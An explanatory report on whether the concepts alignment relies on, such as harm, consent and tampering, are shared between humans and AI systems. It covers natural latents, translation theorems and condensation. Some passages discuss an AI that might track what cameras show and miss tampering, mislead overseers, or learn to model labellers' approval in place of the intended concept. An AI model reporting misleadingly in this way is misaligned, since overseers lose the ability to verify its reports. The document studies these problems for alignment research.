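# Whether the concepts that matter for AI alignment lie within what humans and AI systems can both observe

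## What does it mean for a concept to lie within shared experience?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Instructions such as "do not harm the patient", "ask for consent first" and "raise the alarm if somebody tampers with the camera" depend on concepts. Such an instruction works only if the system's concepts of harm, consent and tampering are close enough to the human ones, and people can rely on it only if they can find out whether the system followed it. Both conditions depend partly on experience. People formed their concepts in a world they see, touch and measure, while an AI system forms its own from data, which may cover the same world, a small part of it, or features of it that no person has ever perceived.

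In this report, a concept is a summary, such as "tree" or "temperature", that a mind uses to predict or judge many particular cases. Such a summary can be much shorter than a full description. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that describing an apple atom by atom takes something like 10^25 numbers, but someone who wants to catch the apple needs little more than its position and momentum. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how people build reusable concepts like "water", "hand" and "price" from a stream of experience, then split, merge and rename them as their explanations improve. An ontology is the whole set of concepts that a person or an AI system uses to model the world.

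*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between observables and latent variables with an AI system that answers questions about the weather. The system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which are observables because it can read them directly from its data. Sunshine isn't measured, so it is a latent variable, which the system has to infer from the measurements that sunshine affects. These labels depend on the observer, so sunshine would be an observable for a system that received data from a sunshine recorder. Most of what people care about is latent in this sense, because the retina registers only patterns of light, from which the brain infers "friend" or "home".

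### The natural abstraction hypothesis and its conditions

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a wide variety of minds will converge on much the same concepts (usually called "abstractions" in this literature) because the world's structure favours them. John Wentworth, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), broke it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information about it that matters far away. The second is that these summaries are the concepts humans use in everyday thought and language. The third is that many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

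Wentworth's example of a good summary is the angle of a gear. The gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but its angle is all anyone needs to know about it to predict the rest of the gearbox. Let X be the detailed state of the gear and Y something elsewhere in the machine. A summary f(X) is good enough for predicting Y if P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), which means that once an observer knows the summary, further detail about X doesn't improve their prediction of Y.

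Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, read the hypothesis as claiming that different minds learn different subsets of a common pool of concepts. They take the pool to be roughly discrete, so a mind might track a gear's rotation speed or its temperature but not an arbitrary weighted sum of the two. A general-purpose mind can also learn concepts from the pool that it lacks. For example, someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples after moving somewhere cold. If AI systems draw on the same pool, much of alignment consists of finding the right concept inside the system and directing the system toward it. AISafety.info, an introductory guide to the field, adds that people could teach the system a missing natural concept with little data.

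No one expects this to hold for every pair of observers. In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood imagines two observers who have the same goals and the same freedom to explore the same scene. One looks through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera that is otherwise identical. The first observer forms a concept of blue and the second does not. Harwood thinks few people would count this against the hypothesis, because the difference obviously comes from the camera. The hypothesis therefore has an unstated condition that the two observers have similar sensors, meaning that roughly the same information about the world reaches each of them.

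Harwood extracts three more conditions in the same way. The observers need similar environments, since an isolated islander who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one. They also need similar constraints and goals, which he illustrates with a toy game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. The player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, while a program that has to be short will group them into "top half" and "bottom half". Both programs see the same pixels and are scored the same way, but only the short one has the two concepts. If the scoring changes so that white pixels count on the outer rim and black ones in the middle square, the short program will need "rim" and "middle" instead, and "top half" becomes useless to it.

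Harwood warns that with all four conditions attached, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that minds alike in every respect have the same concepts. One suggested fix, which he reports from a conversation with a colleague, is to treat similarity as a matter of degree. The hypothesis would still rule out a good deal if slightly different goals changed a mind's concepts only slightly, and only wildly different goals changed them a lot. Harwood knew of no work that had measured this.

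Wentworth accepted only one of the four conditions outright, the shared environment. He replied that sensors need not match if the observers are capable enough. He treated goals and constraints as the real test, saying it would count against the hypothesis if capable, general-purpose minds failed to share concepts because their goals differed. His reason is that a mind could in principle manage without the natural concepts, but it would need huge amounts of computation or data. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many conditions convergence has and whether they matter less as minds become more capable.

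Conditional convergence is the weaker position that minds converge on the same concepts if they share enough of their data, environment, tasks and sensory access. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends a version of it by analogy with evolution. Despite having very different ancestors, sharks and dolphins came to look alike because both had to move fast through water. Their shape also depended on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like either. On this view, two learners under similar pressures can agree closely and then diverge when the pressures change. Much of the evidence that AI systems share concepts with people, or with one another, fits both positions because the systems being compared have so much in common.

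Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, reach a similar view from neuroscience. An organism's umwelt is the part of the world it can sense and act on. Bees, for example, cannot see red, but they can see ultraviolet markings on flowers that people cannot. Bosch and colleagues expect some systems to share some representations where their constraints overlap. On this view, systems with completely different senses could still share concepts. Sight, touch, echolocation and whiskers deliver very different signals, but all four can reveal a solid obstacle.

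### What sensors leave out

Even temperature and pressure, the usual examples of natural concepts, depend on what an observer can measure. A full description of a box of gas gives the position and velocity of every molecule, which is far more than any ordinary instrument can measure. Collisions make these details unpredictable, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules remain predictable, and temperature and pressure follow from them. A small error δ in the initial measurement grows roughly as δ·e^(λt), where λ depends on the gas, so measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast of the molecules' motion by only ln(1000)/λ, a tiny fraction of a second.

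An observer with ordinary instruments who cares about the position of one particular gas molecule still cannot forecast where it will be a minute from now any better than the temperature, pressure and volume already allow. The observer's sensors group the possible detailed states of the gas into sets whose members look the same. The observer can ignore some of the differences between those sets but cannot see differences within them. Similarly, a black-and-white camera turns a red patch and a green patch of equal brightness into the same grey. The grey alone is not enough to tell them apart, though other clues in the scene might be. An observer with extremely precise sensors and an interest in very short times would have a use for concepts that the rest of us could not apply.

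It is debatable how much this should worry someone who believes in natural concepts. The exponential growth of errors supports their view, because it means observers with quite different instruments end up with the same short list for almost any practical forecast. But *an ontology of representations limits of universality* (2026), a critical essay on LessWrong, argues that even for the gas, getting from molecules to "natural" variables takes substantive choices and assumptions. The gas is the best case for observer-independent concepts, and a dependence on the observer that barely matters there could matter much more for a concept like fairness.

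### The overlap between people and AI systems

The overlap consists of what both humans and an AI system can observe, directly or through instruments, and the concepts those observations determine. It can be smaller than what either side observes. For example, the theorems in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) assume only that two agents agree on some observables, so each agent may have others.

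Things can enter the overlap by direct observation, as when a person and a robot's camera face the same table. Instruments can widen the overlap. Before 1846, Neptune was a latent variable for astronomers, who had inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. That year, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the predicted position and saw Neptune about one degree away. Friedl and colleagues represent the telescope as an extra input to Galle's decision, and the same representation works for a thermal camera, a blood test or a log file.

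The remaining route is testimony and recorded data, which gives current AI systems more access to human experience than any other route. A language model has never felt cold, but it has been trained on a vast number of sentences by people who have. Records also reflect their makers' choices. *An ontology of representations limits of universality* points out that people design satellites according to human physics and aim them at regions they find interesting, and that medical scans reflect doctors' diagnostic categories. A system that learns from such records starts with data that people have already selected and described. This makes today's systems more likely to agree with human concepts, but that agreement tells us less about a system that gathers its own data. Human records can also contain things that people haven't noticed, such as patterns in a scan that no radiologist has ever seen.

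A human and an AI system can observe the same things without sharing the same concepts. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to a human operator. The operator receives all the same data as the drone but cannot make sense of the LiDAR points, so the drone may have a much better idea of the size and distance of nearby objects. Chess is an even clearer example, because both players can see the whole board. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the self-taught chess program AlphaZero, distinguishes the knowledge that humans and the machine share from the knowledge that only humans or only the machine has.

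### Which concepts alignment needs

A concept is relevant to alignment if people need it to state what an AI system should do, or to check whether the system did it. We can distinguish four kinds of these concepts by how they relate to what people can observe.

Many of the concepts that matter for alignment are things people value, such as health, other people, forests or music. Wentworth stresses that humans care about objects at this level and not about the arrangement of particles beneath them. These things are the inputs to human values, and they can be natural concepts even if the values themselves are not, a possibility AISafety.info allows.

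The valuing itself, expressed in words like "good" and "fair", is much more contested. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), the researcher davidad argues that recent language models have grasped a natural concept of goodness. The other participant answers that neither people nor models have found one, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar situations. The two also disagree about particular cases, including the moral weight of early abortion. They have much the same facts about embryos, so more observation alone may not resolve their disagreement.

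Overseers also need a different kind of concept, such as deception or sensor tampering, to describe whether they are being misled. These facts can change while what the overseers observe stays the same. In a variant of the weather example, the wind gauge jams and from then on always shows "no wind". On a calm day this reading is correct, so it doesn't reveal the jam. Someone who wants to know whether to trust the gauge needs both the concept of a jammed gauge and evidence besides the reading.

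Other concepts concern the AI system's own internal states, such as what it represents as true and what it is aiming at. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world, given what it observes. Two systems could therefore give the same false answer, one honestly and one not. Developers see the answer, but the system's beliefs are latent for them unless they can interpret its internals.

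Everyday instructions often mix these kinds. Whether a patient consented depends on what the patient understood, which is a fact about a person, and on how much understanding should count as enough, which is a value judgement. If the AI system gave the explanation, consent also depends on whether the system was honest.

For each such concept, the question of shared experience has two parts: whether the AI system has the human concept, and whether people can check how the system applies it. A claim is checkable if people can establish its truth themselves, with or without tools. Either condition can hold without the other. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses image classifiers that recognise apples well but label an apple a toaster once somebody adds a little carefully chosen noise. Their concept of an apple differs from the human one, and anyone who looks at the picture can tell.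 In the opposite case, the drone might report, from LiDAR alone and in the dark, that a person is standing by the wall. Its concept of a person may be exactly the same as the operator's, but the operator cannot confirm the report without a lamp or a walk to the wall. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI share all their variables, yet the developers still cannot reward an answer about a latent variable by comparing it with the truth.

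Some instances of a concept are also easier to check than others. For example, a guard can see tape over a camera lens but may be unable to tell from a monitor that someone has replaced the live feed with last night's recording.

Those who think conditional convergence is enough for alignment believe that human values concern a world humans observe, and that an AI system learning about that world will come to share the concepts those values depend on. Where the system observes more than people do, they expect instruments and explanations to make the additional observations accessible to people.

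Some people think it is not enough for an AI system to have human concepts, because a capable system will reason through variables, drawn from its sensors or data, that people cannot check. They argue that such a system could have every human concept and still apply one wrongly without anyone being able to tell.

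## What must two observers share if they agree on only some observations?

A person and an AI system may expect the same footage from a pair of security cameras, while the AI also reads thermal sensors and network logs that no person has looked at. Their agreement about the footage doesn't mean they explain it with the same concepts. Two models can make identical predictions using completely different latent variables, a problem that *Natural Latents* associates with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wentworth and Lorell found the condition under which a latent variable in one model can always be recovered from the other model.

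### The translation theorem

Their theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Here, Alice can stand for a person and Bob for an AI system. The theorem rests on two assumptions about a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the readings of two cameras.

One assumption is agreement on observables, which means that both models assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. Bob may have many other sensors, and he and Alice may disagree about all of them. But they must agree on how to divide what they both see into X₁ and X₂.

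The other assumption, mediation, is that each agent's latent variable Λ accounts for all of the dependence between the two observables, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). If X₁ and X₂ are rolls of a die with an unknown bias, one roll changes Alice's expectations about the other only by changing her estimate of the bias. This conditional independence has to hold in each agent's own model, whether or not that model is accurate.

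A latent variable is redundant if an observer can recover it from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. For example, an observer can work out the colour of a photographed bicycle from any small patch of it. A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is a natural latent for two well-separated parts of the gas. An observer can measure it in either part, and once they know it, the detailed state of one part doesn't help them predict the other.

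According to the theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of any mediating latent variable Bob might use if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The reason it works is that Bob's latent variable is the only channel through which X₁ and X₂ share information. Alice's latent variable is present in full in both observables, so it must also be present in the channel. The argument survives approximation, with errors measured by entropy. H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B. It is zero if B determines A, and one bit if A is a fair coin toss that B does nothing to predict. The mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share for someone who knows Λ. With Λᴬ for Alice's latent variable and Λᴮ for Bob's, the bound is

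H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λᴮ) + H(Λᴬ | X₁) + H(Λᴬ | X₂).

The bound follows from considering someone who knows Λᴮ but is still unsure about Λᴬ. After they observe X₁, at most H(Λᴬ | X₁) bits of their uncertainty remain, and the rest is the information X₁ gave them about Λᴬ. That information can't exceed what X₁ gives them about Λᴬ and X₂ together. This joint information is at most the I(X₁; X₂ | Λᴮ) bits that X₁ and X₂ share given Λᴮ, plus the H(Λᴬ | X₂) bits of uncertainty about Λᴬ that remain when X₂ is known. Adding the three terms gives the bound, which is Bob's mediation error plus Alice's redundancy error for each observable.

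The "only if" half has a short proof. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially accounts for the connection between the two. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every choice Bob could make, her latent variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. It must also mediate between X₁ and X₂. Otherwise she could pick a constant, which is a function of any variable but carries no information about X₁ or X₂.

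If Bob's latent variable is natural too, the theorem applies in both directions and each agent's variable is a function of the other's. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, which can mean very little. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are video files, and Bob's latent variable is the first file, stored unprocessed. Alice's concept of a bicycle's colour is a function of that variable only because the colour could be computed from the pixels. *Natural Latents* gives an informal reason to expect a closer match. A natural latent contains the least information that can connect the two observables, so a system with limited memory or bandwidth has an incentive to store it instead of the file. Even then, the agents have to find out which of their words or internal states correspond.

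Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), and the two observables must be independent given that shared value. If every combination of readings is possible, however unlikely, the functions must be constant, so an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent. The interesting cases are therefore approximate. *Natural Latents* gives an example in which Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the majority result, and then does the same again with that coin. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The second batch nearly determines the majority result of the first, with an error of about 0.058 bits that comes mostly from almost fair coins. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias can work out Carol's majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

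How the agents group their observations also matters. A die's bias is a poor natural latent for individual rolls, because a single roll reveals very little about it, but it is a good one for two batches of 500 rolls.

### Two cameras and a diamond

In a simple example of the theorem, let V be 1 if a diamond is in its vault and 0 if it is gone, with both equally likely. Two cameras each report V, and each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other. For someone who knows V, one camera's reading doesn't help predict the other's, so V mediates exactly. Someone who sees only one camera has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty left about V, and this is the redundancy error. V is therefore an approximate natural latent. If Bob expects the same readings from the cameras as Alice, and his latent variable mediates exactly, then it leaves at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about V. Someone who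 could read Bob's latent variable could therefore guess whether the diamond is there and be wrong at most about 8% of the time.

Now suppose a thief sometimes interferes with the video system and flips both cameras' readings. Let R be 1 when this happens and 0 when it doesn't, independently of V. Both cameras now report, with their usual 1% errors, W = V XOR R, which is 1 if exactly one of V and R is 1. W, or "what the cameras show", mediates exactly, and each camera reveals W as well as it used to reveal V. V no longer mediates exactly, because even someone who knows where the diamond is can learn from one camera's reading whether the other's has probably been flipped. How much this matters depends on how often the thief interferes.

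| How often the readings flip | Uncertainty about V for someone who knows W | Uncertainty about V for someone who sees one camera | Information the cameras still share for someone who knows V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.01 bits | 0.09 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.08 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.47 bits | 0.49 bits | 0.37 bits |
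| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.86 bits |

If the readings flip half the time, the cameras carry no information about the diamond, so Alice and Bob can agree perfectly about the footage and still share only W. Suppose Bob also has an access log that records tampering, and he models V and R separately. His two variables together determine W, as the theorem requires. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that another observer in Bob's place, who agrees with Alice about the footage, has any variable for the diamond.

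Rare tampering is more worrying for alignment. At one flip in a thousand, V is still a good natural latent, and the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent variable leaves no more than about 0.17 bits of uncertainty about it. But a Bob who tracks only W, what the cameras show, meets that guarantee too, since W leaves just 0.01 bits of uncertainty about V. The theorem averages error over everything that might happen, so very rare events contribute almost nothing. V and W differ only in those rare cases, which are the ones a guard cares about most.

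More shared observations can separate the two concepts. Suppose two guards also look into the vault, and Alice and Bob agree about what the guards will report. If the guards make few mistakes and the thief can't fool them, V is a natural latent for their reports even when the thief flips the cameras half the time. Bob must then have the information to answer a question about the diamond, whatever else he observes.

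### If people predict nearly as well as the AI

Real observers never agree exactly. A capable AI system will probably extract at least a little more from the footage than a person can. If the theorem held up under small disagreements about the observables, the natural latents in people's models should be approximately recoverable from an AI system's model wherever people predict nearly as well as the system does, even if it is superintelligent. Concepts would fail to translate only where the system predicts much better than people do.

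We can score each forecaster by surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability they gave to what happened. If the AI's probabilities are correct, the person's average surprise exceeds the AI's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions, measured in bits. "Nearly as well" would mean that this divergence is small.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an essay from 2024, shows that keeping a gap of this kind small is not enough to make two observers' natural latents agree. Its counterexample is a channel that receives a million random bits and sends out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the hardware is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly one in a quadrillion. The million-bit message is a natural latent in Alice's model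 because it is present at both ends. In Bob's model the two ends have nothing in common, so the natural latent is empty. Each latent has an error of only about a billionth of a bit in its own observer's model.

The divergence between the two models is about 50 bits in either direction. If Alice is right, her total surprise at the input and output is a million bits and Bob's is a million and fifty. By that measure he predicts 99.995% as well as she does, yet their natural latents differ by a million bits. Bob does so well because every output bit that matches the input doubles the odds he gives to a working channel. After about fifty matches he thinks the channel is as likely to work as not, and soon afterwards he predicts the rest of the output almost perfectly.

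A longer channel makes the mismatch worse. For a channel of n bits and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᵐ, the divergence is about m bits and the errors of the two latents are about n · 2⁻ᵐ. If m grows as twice the logarithm of n, the errors shrink toward zero while the gap between the latents grows exponentially faster than the divergence, so there is no general bound on the gap in terms of the divergence alone.

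Several commenters on the essay doubted that this counts against natural latents. One pointed out that a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly overturn a neuroscientist's whole picture of the brain, so a few bits should sometimes change a mind's concepts drastically. Another reply was that a sensible reasoner with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate set of concepts for each and ask which hypothesis is true, instead of looking for one latent variable for the mixture. It is also unclear whether people's experience and an AI system's training data ever differ in the way Alice's and Bob's beliefs do.

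The example also depends on the observation being very large. Two cameras that each report one bit have only four possible joint readings. If Alice and Bob give nearly the same probability to each of the four, then a variable that is close to natural in her model is close to natural in his, and the translation still works with a slightly larger error. Inferring from similar forecasts that concepts will translate is therefore safest for narrow questions on which people and the AI system give almost identical forecasts, and least safe for rich observations, such as hours of video, where a total gap of fifty bits would look negligible.

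### Attempts to repair the theorem

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests choosing natural latents more carefully, by resampling. Given the input, an agent samples a new output from its own model, and given the output, it samples a new input. These resampled values form a latent variable that is natural whenever a good natural latent exists. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but for any given value of the latent, they disagree by only about 100 bits about what it implies for the input and output. A July 2024 addition to the essay extends this result to all distributions, with a bound that gets worse as the number of variables grows.

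*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* gives a related result about a weighted average of several models. A firm might average several models of share prices and find that "market conditions" is a natural latent in the average, meaning that half the shares are enough to estimate it and the other half add little. If this remains true however the firm changes the weights, then market conditions must be a natural latent in every model. If one of the models just produced random prices, giving it more weight would stop market conditions from being a natural latent in the average. In principle, the same test could apply to a human's model and an AI's model of the same observations. The channel example fails this test, as it should, because neither Alice's message nor Bob's empty latent stays natural when the weights change.

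*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* takes a more radical approach and replaces probabilities altogether with the lengths of computer programs. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that considers every program that could have generated its data and favours the short ones. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that turns y into x.

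Let x₁, …, xₙ be pieces of data. A string Λ mediates between them if the shortest description of all the pieces together consists of Λ plus a separate remainder for each piece. A string Λ′ is redundant if, for each piece, Λ′ plus some remainder is a shortest description of that piece alone. Λ must contain anything relevant to two or more pieces, while Λ′ can contain only what all the pieces have in common, so a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ. Its length, K(Λ′ | Λ), is at most of the order of the errors in the two conditions plus log K(x), where x is all the data together. If two agents each find a string with both properties, short programs can convert either string into the other.

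In the essay's example, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and says "one of those". The bartender points at a picture on the menu to check, then brings a drink that matches what the customer expected. Suppose both have seen the same eight drinks. Drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 share one natural latent, 3 and 4 share another, and 6 and 8 share a third, with nothing in common across the groups. If both look for such a division, they will find the same three groups and nearly equivalent descriptions of each, so the customer can order by pointing once.

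This version of the theorem avoids the tiny-mixtures problem because it uses no probabilities for the agents to disagree about. It requires both agents to have exactly the same data, already divided into the same pieces, which *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* calls its "most egregious simplification". Each must also rely only on background knowledge it expects the other to have. A person and an AI system might meet these conditions for a shared folder of recordings, but not for everything each has experienced. The shortest program also cannot be computed in general. A reviewer noted that the essay had no rigorous example of such a latent, and suggested that an agent's goals also affect which categories are useful to it.

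### The 2026 proof about uncertain latents

Many everyday concepts fall short of redundancy because no single observation determines them. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives an example. On a cold morning your bathroom mirror may fog up and you may have goose pimples, and both depend on the temperature. Suppose that once you have checked either one, checking the other gives you no more information about the temperature. You still don't know the exact temperature. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, which means that it mediates and that each observable gives all the information about it that both together would give. A deterministic natural latent must instead be nearly recoverable from each observable, as in the translation theorem.

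The stochastic condition is easier to meet, but the deterministic one gives a cleaner translation. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. They offered a bounty for a proof, then published their own in 2025. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it that Wentworth and Lorell could not repair. In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, Lorell produced a new proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

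The new theorem covers any two observables X and Y with finitely many values, and any latent variable Λ. There is always a function Γ of the two observables such that

I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ C · [I(X; Y | Λ) + I(Λ; Y | X) + I(Λ; X | Y)].

The left side is the total error of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the right side contains the total error of Λ as a stochastic one. The constant C is the same for every distribution. Lorell's first proof had C = 1,771, and others soon reduced it to 698 and then to 96. Numerical experiments suggest that the smallest C that works is about 2, and another proof shows that it is at least 1.948. A later Lean proof extends the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

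For agents with few observables, even a factor of 96 is too large for the theorem to be useful. In the case without tampering, V has a stochastic error of about 0.12 bits, so the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error below about 11 bits, although V holds just one bit. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, gets a better bound from two much simpler latents, one that copies an observable and one that is constant. The better of the two always has an error no larger than the smallest of I(X; Y), H(X | Y) and H(Y | X). For the two cameras, copying one camera's reading gives an error of 0.14 bits, close to V's 0.12. The new theorem is more useful for large systems in which the stochastic errors are tiny. There, a theorist who finds a concept that meets the easier, stochastic condition can be sure that a more translatable, deterministic concept also exists with a small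 error. The second concept may differ from the first. In the bathroom, it would be something like "cold enough to fog the mirror" rather than the temperature.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables under discussion, but real ontologies have many concepts that apply to different, overlapping parts of the world. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat developed a theory called condensation to handle this, and *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) explains the definitions with worked examples. The theory starts from data compression, where variables that share structure take fewer bits to describe together than separately. But ordinary compression can mix all the information, so that a reader has to unpack the entire file to answer one question. Condensation requires a description divided into parts, so that a reader needs only a few of them to answer each question.

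The theory begins with "given variables" on which the agents agree, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Each latent variable is labeled with the given variables it contributes to, and the latent variables that contribute to a given variable must together determine it. For every group of given variables, a scoring rule adds up the information in all the latent variables that contribute to any member of the group and compares the total with the smallest number of bits that could describe the group. A model that stores everything in one big latent variable scores well on the full set but very badly on each variable alone, because even a question about one variable requires all the information.

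For example, points scattered on a page might form four clusters, which themselves form two pairs. A well-condensed model has one latent variable for the location of each pair, another for the location of each cluster, and a bit of noise for each point. Even a single point is enough to estimate the location of its cluster. In a perfect condensation, anyone can recover each latent variable exactly from any one of the given variables it contributes to. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same given variables, their latent variables must agree group by group. For any group of given variables, each agent has a collection made up of the latent variable for exactly that group and the latent variables for all larger groups that contain it, and one agent's collection determines the other's. The agreement of two natural latents is the special case with only one shared latent variable.

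In the vault example, the given variables are the reports of two cameras and two guards, and a thief flips the cameras half the time. No single latent variable is redundant across all four reports, because the cameras and the guards have nothing in common. But the cameras share W, the guards share V, and these two latent variables form an approximate condensation. Any other agent with a good condensation of the same four reports should have both. Tampering is then a mismatch between two shared concepts, even though it isn't redundant in any of the reports. Without the guards, Alice would have had nothing to compare W with.

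As with natural latents, perfect cases are rare, and near-perfect condensations lead to weaker agreement. In some of them, each latent variable in one model corresponds to a small set of latent variables in the other rather than to just one. For example, two agents might summarise a random walk by recording its position at different moments. Each recorded position is fairly predictable from a few of the other agent's, but none has an exact counterpart. A similar problem arises in visual scenes, because a tree's position and the shape of one of its branches are properties at nearby scales, and the data may not separate them cleanly. Eisenstat is still looking for natural examples that satisfy the stronger conditions.

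### Learning from views that partly overlap

Machine-learning theorists study the same question through identifiability. A latent variable is identifiable if the data determine it, up to some harmless relabelling such as a change of units. Suppose one observer's data are x₁ = f₁(c, s₁) and another's are x₂ = f₂(c, s₂), where c is whatever affects both observers' data, s₁ affects only the first observer's, and s₂ affects only the second's. For example, a person might see an object's shape (c) and colour (s₁), while a robot with LiDAR measures its shape (c) and exact distance (s₂).

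We can train one encoder, g₁, on the first view and another, g₂, on the second, so that their outputs always match when both observers look at the same scene. Changing s₁ while c and s₂ stay fixed doesn't change x₂, so it doesn't change g₂(x₂) either. Since g₁(x₁) has to match g₂(x₂), it cannot depend on s₁. By the same argument, g₂(x₂) cannot depend on s₂, so both outputs depend only on the shared part c. If training also makes the encoders keep as much information as possible, their output is a one-to-one relabelling of c. With three or more observers, each pair may share a different part of the world, and the same argument applies to each pair.

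This gives a method for finding shared concepts, whereas the natural latents theorem shows only that a translation exists. But the argument assumes that s₁ can vary freely while c stays fixed, and that each view contains enough information to recover all the variables behind it. The tampered cameras violate the second assumption, because no one can recover both V and R from a single bit. Training on the two feeds would produce W. The relabelling also causes a problem when c contains several concepts, because an encoder could scramble shape and size together and still count as having recovered them. Stronger assumptions about how the variables are distributed narrow the possible relabellings. For example, if the variables are independent and Gaussian, some training methods provably recover them up to a rotation, which can still mix one variable with another.

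Here too, two models can almost agree in their everyday predictions and still represent the input very differently. Many classifiers, and language models when they choose the next word, give an answer y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the model's internal representation of the input x and g(y) is a vector for the answer. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities over a varied enough range of inputs and answers, their representations are linear transformations of each other. This doesn't follow if the probabilities are only almost the same. Suppose one model gives an unlikely answer a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion. This adds only about 0.00002 bits to the divergence between them, but the representations have to produce a millionfold difference in the odds. The difference shows up in answers to which both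 models give very low probability, such as "someone has tampered with the cameras".

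## Do human values concern only what humans can observe?

The translation theorems apply to concepts that two agents can recover from observations they share. The theorems are useful for alignment only if the things people care about are concepts of this kind. The main argument that human values meet this condition begins with how human goals evolved.

### The argument from evolved goals

An animal can respond only to differences it can detect, so natural selection cannot favour a drive that distinguishes between situations the animal cannot tell apart. Antelopes can evolve a fear of lions because they can see and smell them, but a fear of one particular air molecule would never change what an antelope did. We should therefore expect evolved creatures to have goals about things they can detect or infer from their senses, a conclusion Wentworth has endorsed.

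Human values come partly from culture and reflection, and people learn their culture through their senses. They express their values in terms of things in the world as they have modelled it from observation, such as friends, forests and homes. An AI system that predicts this world well will probably need variables for the same things, because much of what happens depends on them.

*Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, a question posted on an internet forum, applies this reasoning to systems that learn to predict the whole internet. Its author struggles to imagine a simpler set of concepts that would predict what people write, because human interactions depend so heavily on things like betrayal, autonomy and fairness. The system's concept of fairness would be fuzzy, but no fuzzier than ours. A concept like "pretending to be honourable while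 gathering power" is much rarer in the text than ordinary honour, so the author sees no reason to expect a system to learn it instead.

The most hopeful version of this argument is called "alignment by default". A system forms a compact representation of human values while learning to predict the world. When developers then train it on examples of good and bad outcomes, it uses that representation instead of building a new one.

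The people who label the examples make mistakes, so a system could fit the labels more closely by modelling the labellers, and it would then learn what they approve of. A possible remedy is to use labels noisy enough that modelling the labellers helps very little, but accurate enough to identify the right concept. This could work for random mistakes, which no system can predict, but it would not work if the labellers all made the same mistake, such as approving of any outcome that looked good on camera.

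The argument from evolution is a good reason to think human goals are connected to what people can sense, but a poor reason to think people can always tell whether they have achieved them. Pacific salmon die after spawning, before their eggs hatch, so they never find out whether their young survive. Selection still shaped their behaviour, because salmon that chose suitable gravel left more descendants. A drive needs a cue that the animal can sense when it acts, and the cue has to go with success often enough over many generations, but the animal doesn't need to observe the success. Similarly, people plant trees and write wills even though they may never see the results.

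### What people value and how they value it

We can write a person's values as a function u(Λ₁, …, Λₙ), where the inputs are latent variables, such as whether a friend is healthy or a forest is still standing, and u gives the value of each combination. Two people can share all the inputs and have very different functions. For example, they might agree about how many trees a new road would destroy and how many lives it would save, but disagree about whether to build it.

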